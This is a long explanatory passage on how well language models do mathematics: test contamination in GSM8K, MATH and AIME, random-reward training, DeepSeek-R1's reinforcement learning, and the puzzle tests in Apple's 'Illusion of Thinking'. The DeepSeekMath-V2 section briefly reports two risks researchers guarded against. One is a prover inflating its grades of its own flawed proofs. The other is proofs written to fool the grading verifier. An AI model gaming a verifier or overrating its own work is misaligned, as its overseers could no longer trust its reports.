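A lower score on reworded questions like GSM-Symbolic's does not prove contamination, so several groups looked for it more directly.

### How questions leak, and how to tell

Most training text comes from the web, where people post benchmark questions with their solutions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions public code repositories that store both. Questions can also enter the training data indirectly. *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (Srivastava, M B and colleagues, 2024) lists paraphrases, and practice problems generated by another model that had itself been trained on benchmark questions. A score can also be too high without any leak if developers train many versions of a model and release the one that does best on the benchmark.

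The simplest check is to search the training data for long runs of words from the test. Developers do this to remove copies before training. The search misses paraphrases, though, and outsiders can rarely repeat it because few companies release their training data.

Without the data, researchers can look at how probable the model finds a test question. Training on a text raises the probability that the model assigns to each of its tokens. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, used the measure

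(1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where the xᵢ are the tokens of the question and c is its length in characters. Dividing by c makes long and short questions comparable, even between models that split text into tokens differently. A high value may mean that the model has seen the question, but ordinary phrasing raises it too. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, add that a developer can easily defeat such checks by training on reworded questions.

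A more telling check is to cut a question off partway and let the model continue. The exact ending of a long question is very hard to guess, so a word-for-word continuation is strong evidence that the question was in the model's training data.

None of these checks measures how much contamination has raised a score. Researchers need new questions that are as hard as the old ones to measure that.

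### A thousand new school problems

Zhang and colleagues worked at Scale AI, a training data company that paid people about $180,000 to produce a new counterpart to GSM8K. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a set number of steps, without help from a language model. Other people then solved the new problems without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this check and a final audit. Their answers tended to be slightly larger than GSM8K's, so the researchers removed more problems until the answer sizes matched. The remaining 1,205 problems make up GSM1k, which the researchers kept private.

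They checked in three ways that GSM8K and GSM1k were equally hard. Nineteen people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems. Two language models with training data from before GSM8K existed also scored about the same on both sets. This last check is weak because one of the models, GPT-2, solves under 1% of either set, which leaves little room for a difference to show. If anything, GSM1k seems slightly easier, so difficulty is unlikely to explain a lower score on it.

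| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points | Drop with a different prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |

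The largest drop was 8 points, and the leading models lost little or nothing. Chance gives each drop a margin of error of 2 to 4 points, and the size of the drop also depends on the prompt. With the first prompt, DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL got only 18.7% of GSM8K right and did slightly better on GSM1k. The second prompt used solved examples from outside GSM8K and a different phrase to introduce the answer. With that prompt, the model got 76.0% of GSM8K right, probably because the scoring program could now find its answers, and it did 6.4 points worse on GSM1k. The drop for any one model is therefore unreliable. The pattern within families is more reliable, since nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems.

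Memorization explains part of this. Models that assigned GSM8K's questions a higher probability tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36, but there were clear exceptions. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops even though it assigned the questions a rather low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspected that its training had leaked the correct reasoning without the questions. The Llemma models, whose developers had found a few GSM8K questions in the training data, showed almost no drop.

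Zhang and colleagues stressed that models with inflated scores could still solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved just over half of the GSM1k problems, nearly as many as Llama-2-70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters. A model that only recalled answers would have scored close to zero.

The leading models might have shown no drop in score because their developers removed the test questions from the training data more carefully, or because the models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues leaned towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and they thought it unlikely that the company had cleaned the data only for its largest model.

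### How many questions did the model memorize?

A small drop can go with a lot of memorization. Suppose a model has memorized a share m of the public questions and always gets those right, and suppose it solves the rest at the same rate f as fresh questions. Then

public score = m + (1 − m) × f

If the model scores 90% on the public test and 84% on fresh questions,

m = (0.90 − 0.84) / (1 − 0.84) = 0.375

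The model has memorized 37.5% of the test, yet its score is only 6 points too high, because it could have solved 84% of the memorized questions anyway.

The same formula gives 29% for Math-Shepherd but only 12% for Yi-6B-Chat, although Yi-6B-Chat had the larger drop, because a weak model gains more from each question it memorizes. For GPT-4o, a true drop of 2 points could easily have gone unnoticed, and would mean it had memorized 28% of GSM8K. So GSM1k shows that memorization raised GPT-4o's GSM8K score very little, if at all, but not that its training data was clean.

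### MATH problems as programs

Results on harder problems looked much worse for the models. Srivastava and colleagues turned 2,060 of the 5,000 test problems in MATH into short programs that generate new versions. One original problem is to find the probability that the two E's are not next to each other when someone shuffles the letters of SIXTEEN. For a word of n letters with two E's, the answer is 1 − 2/n, or 5/7 for SIXTEEN. The program makes up new words of different lengths. GPT-4 solved the original but only one of three new versions.

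Models got credit for a problem only if they solved the original and all three new versions. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 26.0% on the originals to 10.8% on this stricter measure. The researchers called this relative decrease of 58% the "reasoning gap", which was as large as 80% for other models. GPT-4's result was worse than the 58% suggests, because the 10.8% includes 239 problems that could not be varied. Of the 1,060 other problems it had originally solved, it solved every version of only 302, or 28%.

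As on GSM-IC, occasional mistakes lower a model's score sharply when a problem counts only if the model solves every version. But Srivastava and colleagues found nearly as large a gap with a single new version, so occasional mistakes cannot be the main reason for the gap.

The prompt was probably one reason for the gap, since it did not ask for a chain of thought. A model that writes out few steps has to rely more on what it remembers. GPT-4 scored 26% on the original problems, less than the 33.6% Minerva had scored in 2022 with one answer per problem. Srivastava and colleagues expected better prompts to narrow the gap.

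Some of the new questions were also harder than the originals, or faulty. In one original, two spinners are labeled with a few small numbers, and the task is to find the probability that the product is a two-digit even number. The program printed in the paper can replace the small numbers with five-digit ones and the two-digit product with a ten-digit one. It also often adds extra numbers to the first spinner, while the text still says that the spinner has four sections. GPT-4 answered "NO SOLUTION" to all three new versions, as its instructions allowed. The researchers took this as a sign that it had not really solved the original, but it may have been a reasonable response to a faulty question.

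### Predicting a score from fresh questions

No fresh test matches an old one exactly. The ConStat method of Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev corrects for this by running a set of other models on both tests and fitting a curve that predicts the old score from the new one. Then

inflation = actual score − predicted score

In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the fresh questions and 72% on the original benchmark. Models that score 60% on the fresh questions typically get 37% on the original, so this model's benchmark score is inflated by 35 points. They count any such inflation as contamination, whether or not the test questions were in the training data.

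To test ConStat, researchers deliberately trained models on benchmark questions or paraphrases of them. ConStat detected 98% of the models that did worse on new questions of the same kind. The best of the older methods detected 71%, even with help that would not be available in practice.

They then examined 20 models from well-known developers. None of the models' scores depended on the exact wording of the questions, so rephrasing a benchmark would have revealed nothing. Using new GSM8K-style questions written by GPT-4 Turbo, they estimated that Mistral-7B's GSM8K score of 39% was about 8 points too high. The same model had lost only 2.7 points on GSM1k. Both estimates are rough, and either is compatible with an inflation of 5 or 6 points.

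Large gaps between different benchmarks are harder to interpret. Phi-2 scored 39 points higher on GSM8K than expected from its score on MathQA, another benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues thought this was probably because MathQA is multiple choice and the model had to answer with a single token, so it couldn't write out its working.

### The 2024 and 2025 competitions

As scores on GSM8K and MATH rose, researchers turned to harder problems from AIME, an American exam whose top scorers qualify for the national olympiad. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams, which have 30 questions each year. They used the contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty. A model that matches the top 10% of contestants one year should match the top 10% the next.

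Most models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than their 2025 results predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored nearly 60 points higher. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent student competition. For any one model, a 10-point gap on 30 questions could be chance. All the models also answered the same questions, so the 2024 exam may have suited language models better than people.

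Wu and colleagues provide more direct evidence for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. They gave each model the first part of a question and counted how often it wrote the rest word for word. In one example from MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, the models saw only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B correctly continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and then gave the right answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question.

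| Exact completions from the first 60% of the question | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. It could neither complete nor answer the newest questions, which rules out the idea that a strong model can guess how such questions end. MinervaMath dates from 2022, so a benchmark can be public for years without models memorizing much of it.

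### Rewards by coin toss

A surprising training result made it more important to know what the Qwen models had memorized. In reinforcement learning for mathematics, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program rewards those with the right final answer, and training makes the rewarded solutions more probable. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave out the rewards at random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the model must already have been able to produce the extra correct answers.

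Random rewards raise a solution's probability about as often as they lower it. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to a limit on how much each training update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with probability 0.5 can only move between 0.4 and 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, and since no probability can exceed 1, the limit doesn't restrict increases. Training would then strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

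Researchers disagree about what Qwen tended to do. Shao and colleagues pointed to its tendency to write Python code in its reasoning, even though nothing ran the code. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of solutions containing code rose from about 65% to over 90% during training, and accuracy rose with it.

Wu and colleagues thought the model was mainly retrieving memorized answers. They trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems with several steps. Correct rewards steadily improved its results, while random rewards gave no reliable gain. This supports their explanation, but the comparison is imperfect. Long calculations are a different task from competition problems, and Wu and colleagues also had to give partial credit for close answers, because the model almost never got all the decimals right.

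They also found a simpler reason for much of the gain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did far worse when questions were in the chat format used for training. Training with random rewards largely restored the score it could already reach without that format, so the low starting score partly reflected under-elicitation.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of retrieval inside the trained model and found that adjusting certain units in its middle layers could raise or lower its accuracy on apparently leaked questions. However, they treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what they wanted to show. MinervaMath was one of the two benchmarks where they saw the largest gains, even though Qwen could complete almost none of that benchmark's questions from memory.

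Other results also suggest that memory is only part of the explanation. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards improved Llama models too, and argued that the limit on updates cannot produce such gains by itself. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment in which OLMo-2, an open model, was trained with random rewards on "questions" made of random tokens. Before each question came an instruction to solve the mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, although the training contained no mathematics to recall. The model had probably learned to set out its reasoning and answer in a useful way.

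Chen and colleagues also cite another group's experiments, in which random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. The random-reward results are therefore weaker evidence of contamination than the completed questions, but they show how far a benchmark score can rise without the model learning any new mathematics.

### Problems newer than the model

Wu and colleagues and Yan and colleagues found the same pattern of contamination in Qwen3, the successor to Qwen2.5. The evidence for the leading closed models is indirect, because nobody outside the companies can search the training data, and the best estimate is still the 10 to 20 points on AIME 2024. New competitions can be affected too. Balunovic and colleagues found online problems similar to eight of the AIME 2025 questions, though these questions were mostly easy and made little difference to the results.

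Skeptics were therefore right to distrust high scores on old public benchmarks, especially from small open models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 is a poor guide to how well the model would do on new problems. But the largest inflation anyone measured on GSM8K, using new questions of the same kind, was about 8 points, so most of the correct answers need another explanation.

Memorized test questions cannot explain success on problems written after a model's training. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% on four competitions held in 2025, including AIME and HMMT. Contestants in the top 1% scored 84.4% on AIME and 66.8% on HMMT. GPT-5 came out after these competitions, so some contamination is possible. OpenAI's o1 came out before HMMT took place in February 2025, so neither o1 nor earlier models could have seen its problems. Models from before September 2024, such as GPT-4o, solved less than 10% of them,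 and o1 did much better.

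## Models trained to reason at length, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI's o1 did much better than GPT-4o on competition problems that neither model could have seen. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes the improvement to reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought, but gives few details. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a similar method much more fully.

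### Rewarding correct answers

DeepSeek built R1-Zero from a base model, which had been trained only to predict text. At each training step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions. A program rewarded solutions whose final answers matched the known ones. It also rewarded keeping the reasoning separate from the answer. Training then adjusted the model's weights to make the better solutions more likely and the worse ones less likely. This stage of training used no worked solutions written by people.

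An older method, PPO, judges each solution with the help of a second network, often about as large as the model itself, which predicts the reward. DeepSeek had introduced a variant that needs less memory, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each solution with the others written for the same question. The advantage of a solution with reward r is

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

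If the model writes four solutions and only the first is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. The correct solution has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. A positive advantage raises a solution's probability and a negative one lowers it.

| Correct solutions out of four | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
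|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 4 | no signal | no signal |

A rare success therefore has a large effect, but the model learns nothing from a question it never solves. If it has a 1% chance of solving a question, about 15% of groups of 16 solutions will include a correct one. If the chance is one in 100,000, about one group in 6,000 will.

Every token in a solution shares the same advantage, so training also reinforces any mistakes in a solution that reaches the right answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proved that valid reasoning still gains on average if it leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose 30% of a model's solutions are valid, and that valid solutions give the right answer 90% of the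 time and flawed ones 20% of the time. In a large group, the average advantage is about +1.0 for valid solutions and −0.4 for flawed ones, even though the reward depends only on the final answer. The condition can fail if a model practises only on 16/64 and the three similar fractions, because striking out the shared digit is invalid but gives the right answer every time, so it earns full rewards.

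R1-Zero wrote over five million solutions during its training, which cost about $200,000 in computing at rental prices, not counting the base model. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for the released model, R1, DeepSeek added training on readable examples and more reinforcement learning.

### Gains on AIME

OpenAI reported in September 2024 that o1 solved 74% of the AIME 2024 problems with one attempt at each, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. The accuracy of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The company later compared several models on this exam and on 15 questions from AIME 2025.

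| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.2% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 75% |
| o1 (December 2024 version) | 79.2% | 80% |

V3 is the most useful comparison for R1, because DeepSeek made both from the same base model but did not train V3 to reason at length. The base model's training text ran to July 2024, after AIME 2024 took place. DeepSeek removed copies of the test questions from it, but paraphrases may have remained. R1 came out before the 2025 questions existed, and it led V3 by 53 points on them, compared with 41 on the 2024 questions. Fifteen questions are too few to make much of the increase, but contamination can't explain R1's lead on the 2025 test.

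### Longer answers

OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation used, both in training and in answering, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computation again.

DeepSeek tested R1 on 366 problems from competitions held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% and used an average of 8,793 tokens per problem for its reasoning. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues had allowed GPT-3 only 20 tokens per problem.

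Repeating GPT-4o's attempts at each problem did not close the gap. Sixteen separate attempts, which cannot build on one another, used more tokens than R1 did, but a majority vote over them hardly improved the score. On AIME 2024, a vote over 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

It is harder to say how much of R1's accuracy comes from length itself. R1 wrote fewer than 7,000 tokens on the easier competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest, so its longest answers were also the most likely to be wrong. When DeepSeek doubled the limit on answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens during R1-Zero's training, both answer length and accuracy jumped. But extra tokens help only if the model does something useful with them. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) had a base model start its answers with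 different openings. Some openings made it write about twice as much as the best one did, yet score lower than it did with no set opening.

### Checking and turning back

Reasoning models often use the extra tokens to check their work. In one solution, R1 has to find a whole number n for which √(n⁴ + 289) is also a whole number. It writes that its formula looks too simple and rechecks the steps that led to it. After getting n = 12, it substitutes the number back and confirms that 12⁴ + 289 = 21,025 = 145². This is a favourable example, because DeepSeek kept only correct solutions in the collection it comes from. Still, GPT-4 did no comparable checking when Arkoudas asked it for subsets of even numbers that add up to 37.

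A better-known example comes from an unfinished version of R1-Zero. The model had to solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides twice, which gave a fourth-degree equation, and then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It returned to the original equation and started again. *DeepSeek-R1* prints only the beginning of the second attempt, so the example doesn't show whether starting again helped.

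DeepSeek also counted how often ten words that suggest second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", appeared in the model's answers. The count rose five- to sevenfold during training, although part of the rise may reflect longer answers. "Wait" was almost absent at first and became common only after about 8,000 steps.

Words like "wait" and "actually" in a model's reasoning don't always indicate useful checking. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model that already reasoned at length, and the training halved its use of such words. Its accuracy did not change on problems it finished both before and after training, so evidently much of its earlier hesitation had not helped.

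Rewarding correct final answers encourages a model to find and fix its errors, because a corrected solution earns the same reward as one that was right from the start. This helps explain why reasoning models recover from mistakes more often than Dziri and colleagues assumed.

### Rewarding whole proofs

A proof has no final number for a program to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and accept invalid proofs when asked to grade them. The researchers therefore trained a model to grade proofs and used its grades as rewards.

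The researchers collected 17,503 proof problems, mostly from olympiads and similar contests, and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians graded a sample of these, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. The researchers then trained a verifier to list the faults in a proof and predict its grade. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its predicted grade and the mathematicians' grade.

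A verifier could still give a bad proof the right grade while inventing the faults. The researchers therefore trained another model to check whether the listed faults were real, and made its rating part of the verifier's reward. That model's average rating of the criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before.

Next they trained a model to write proofs. At first, when they asked it to grade its own proof, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find faults. They therefore required a self-assessment after each proof and used the reward

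0.76 × proof grade + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

The quality depends on how closely the model's own grade matches the verifier's and on whether the faults the model lists are real.

| Verifier's grade | Model's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model receives a higher reward for labelling a worthless proof as worthless than for labelling it correct, and the highest reward for finding and fixing the faults before it finishes.

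The trained model can also revise a proof over several rounds, using its previous draft and self-assessment each time. For the hardest problems, the researchers began with 64 drafts and had the model criticize each one 64 times. In every round they took the 64 best drafts, paired each with eight of its criticisms, and had the model write 512 revisions. They stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds. If each check had only a 10% chance of catching a certain fault and the checks were independent, the fault would survive all 64 about 0.1% of the time. But the same model does all the checking, so it may miss the same fault every time.

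Training also risked teaching the model to write proofs that fool the verifier. DeepSeek had avoided using a model as the judge when it trained R1-Zero for this reason. As the proofs improved, Shao and colleagues kept retraining the verifier on new ones, and in the last two rounds they replaced the human grades with automatic ones based on many checks. The best evidence that this worked comes from mathematicians, who graded the final proofs themselves and put the model at gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

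### New ability, or better use of the old?

Training of this kind might teach a model new mathematics, or only make it use what it already knows more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their base models using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On MinervaMath, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

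For example, suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on each attempt. After training, it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four. Its average accuracy has risen from 5% to 54%, but with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve all ten and the trained model only six.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. They concluded that the training they tested had not produced fundamentally new reasoning. By contrast, distillation, which trains a small model on a stronger model's solutions, increased the number of problems the small model could solve.

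Wen and colleagues objected that pass@k counts lucky guesses. On AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 1,024 random guesses at a question have a 64% chance of including the right answer. They counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was also valid. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. On MATH-500 there was little difference, because the base model soon found valid solutions too.

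Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the base model's solutions to the AIME 2024 problems that it rarely solved. For five of the six problems they could judge, at least one solution was valid. Neither check is conclusive, because this sample is very small, and Wen and colleagues relied on a model with 8 billion parameters to judge most of the reasoning and acknowledge that it makes mistakes.

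Later studies mostly found that short training runs bring out existing ability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got right only after training. The base model solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts. Longer training added a modest improvement in reasoning. Yang compared 20 trained models with the models they started from. Problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts contributed at most 2.1 percentage points to the gain on any test set. The rest of the gain came from finishing within the token limit and answering correctly more often. But all 20 started from models that could already reason at length, so the comparison is little evidence of how models first acquire that ability.

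Wang and colleagues made every answer from Olmo-3-7B, an open base model, begin with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay", and changed nothing else. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% achieved by a version trained with reinforcement learning. The opening contains no mathematics, so the base model must already have been able to solve the additional problems. This also makes it less surprising that random rewards could improve Qwen2.5.

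The researchers then traced the effect to Olmo's training data, where "Okay" began 83% of the machine-written reasoning examples. When they replaced "okay" with "chicken" in some of that data and repeated part of the training, answers that began with "Chicken" scored 37.2%, compared with 2.4% without the replacement. The model had learned to reason from text, and the opening word determined which kind of text it continued.

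Other researchers report that long training, or training on carefully constructed tasks, can produce solutions that the base model never finds. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) explains why such claims are hard to test. When a trained model does something new, it is usually unclear whether the base model was incapable of it or would have done it only very rarely.

This distinction matters less than it seems for long solutions. Suppose training only raises the chance of getting each step right from 90% to 99%, and any wrong step ruins the solution. The chance of completing 50 steps then rises from 0.5% to 61%, and the chance of completing 200 steps rises from less than one in a billion to 13%. The base model would need an impractical number of attempts to find the 200-step solution, even though the trained model uses no new kind of step. The model could not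 learn directly from such a long problem, because it would almost never earn a reward, but it could first become more reliable on shorter ones.

### What the early tests measured

If the ability was mostly latent, scores in the early studies depended on how well it was elicited as well as on the models' capacity. A score of 42% from Olmo-3-7B would have recorded its answers correctly but understated what it could do. Codex showed a similar gap on Shi and colleagues' questions with irrelevant facts, solving nearly all of them at least once in 20 attempts.

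Some of what reinforcement learning brought out in 2025 was probably absent from the models of 2021, so it doesn't follow that GPT-3 could have solved olympiad problems with the right opening word. Olmo-3-7B had trained on long machine-written solutions, which hardly existed when OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020. DeepSeek acknowledges that its base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and on many web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models.

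If reinforcement learning adds ability, the early scores were closer to a true measure of what those models could do, but they still did not show what language models could learn to do. R1 solved 75% of the AIME 2025 questions, while V3 solved 22%. Both models have the same architecture and write one token at a time, so neither feature can explain the difference.

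## Puzzle tests and settings that hide ability, 2025

The reasoning models of early 2025 solved far more competition problems than earlier models, but contamination made it hard to tell how much of the gain was real. Six Apple researchers, four of whom had also written GSM-Symbolic, raised this problem in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They noticed that people did better on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024 while models did worse, perhaps because the models had seen the older exam. They switched to puzzles, which they could enlarge step by step, and checked the solutions with a program.

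### Four puzzles

In the Tower of Hanoi, n discs of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Freeing the largest disc means moving the other n − 1 discs to the spare peg, and they must later move again to sit on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest possible number of moves, then

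M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1

which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Five discs take 31 moves and ten take 1,023.

In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding or jumping. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of lettered blocks.

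Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared models with and without long reasoning. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both modes and compared DeepSeek's R1 with V3, allowing up to 64,000 tokens. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could not run code. A program replayed the moves, and a single illegal move failed the whole attempt.

On the smallest puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did clearly better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero or close to it on large ones. Claude's reasoning mode was nearly perfect at the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight.

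The models also wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, until they neared the size at which accuracy collapsed. They then began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Accuracy collapsed at about the same size even when the prompt included an algorithm for the puzzle.

Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Some readers left out the qualification, including one quoted in VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* who announced that Apple had proved reasoning models "don't actually reason at all". Willison was less impressed. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, he described the paper as a more thorough version of the trick questions people had long used to expose failings in language models.

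The experiment that gave models the algorithms is weaker than it looks. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm determines every move, but critics suggested that the models already knew it. Shojaee and colleagues replied that an algorithm had also failed to help with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle. But that algorithm only tells the model to try every legal move and back up from dead ends. Following it by hand can take much more work than writing out the solution, so its failure to help is not surprising.

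### Room for the answer

The first version of *The Illusion of Thinking* included Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs. With 15 discs, the solution has 32,767 moves, each written as three numbers in brackets. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) counts about 10 tokens per move, and *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) estimates 8.

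| Discs | Moves | Tokens at 8 per move | Tokens at 10 per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,040 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 8,184 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 32,760 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 65,528 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 262,136 | 327,670 |

No model could have written out the solution for 13 or more discs within a 64,000-token limit, however good it was at the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues later removed these sizes from the paper.

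The limit does not explain why models failed with eight discs, where the list of moves takes about 2,500 tokens. Khan and colleagues wrote that the ceiling of about 13 discs matches the failures Apple reported, but the models collapsed well before that. Lawsen acknowledges this and argues that the models chose to stop early, citing an output in which a model broke off its list "to avoid making this too long". Lawrence Chan of METR, an organization that tests AI systems, made a similar argument, quoted in The Decoder. He thought that shorter reasoning on large puzzles showed good judgment, because the models recognized that writing out thousands of moves was a poor method.

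Models cutting their move lists short may account for some failures, but if a model did only that, the moves it listed would still be legal. Shojaee and colleagues found that in the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi, the first illegal move typically came after only 40 to 50 of the 255 moves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the explanation more directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached, and made ten attempts at each size from three to ten discs. The model still struggled at around eight discs. It also wrote less per request on the larger puzzles, even though each answer was short, which is hard to reconcile with Chan's explanation. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse, often moving discs back and forth without breaking any rule.

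Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and others nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran few trials. Asking for a program removes the length problem but makes the test much easier, because the program is a standard textbook exercise. Shojaee and colleagues compared such objections to a student's complaint about having to integrate by hand when software can do it. Their test is a reasonable measure of whether a model can carry out a long procedure unaided, but that ability is much narrower than reasoning in general.

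### Too few seats

The River Crossing puzzles had a more basic fault. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues give the rule for when n pairs can cross in a boat with k seats. With four or more seats, any number of pairs can cross. With two or three seats, a solution exists only if

n ≤ 2k − 1

A three-seat boat can take at most five pairs across. Apple had used it for six or more pairs, so every answer to those puzzles counted as a failure, even a correct statement that no solution exists. GSM-Symbolic's ambiguous distractors had raised a similar doubt about whether the scoring was fair. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles from the revised paper. In their reply to critics, they write that the puzzle's dynamics "shift considerably" at six pairs, but they do not say that the original versions were unsolvable.

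They also replied that most models had already failed the puzzle with three pairs and a two-seat boat, which can be solved in 11 crossings. Claude made its first mistake as early as the fourth crossing. The collapse therefore remains when the impossible puzzles are removed, because accuracy was already near zero on smaller, solvable ones.

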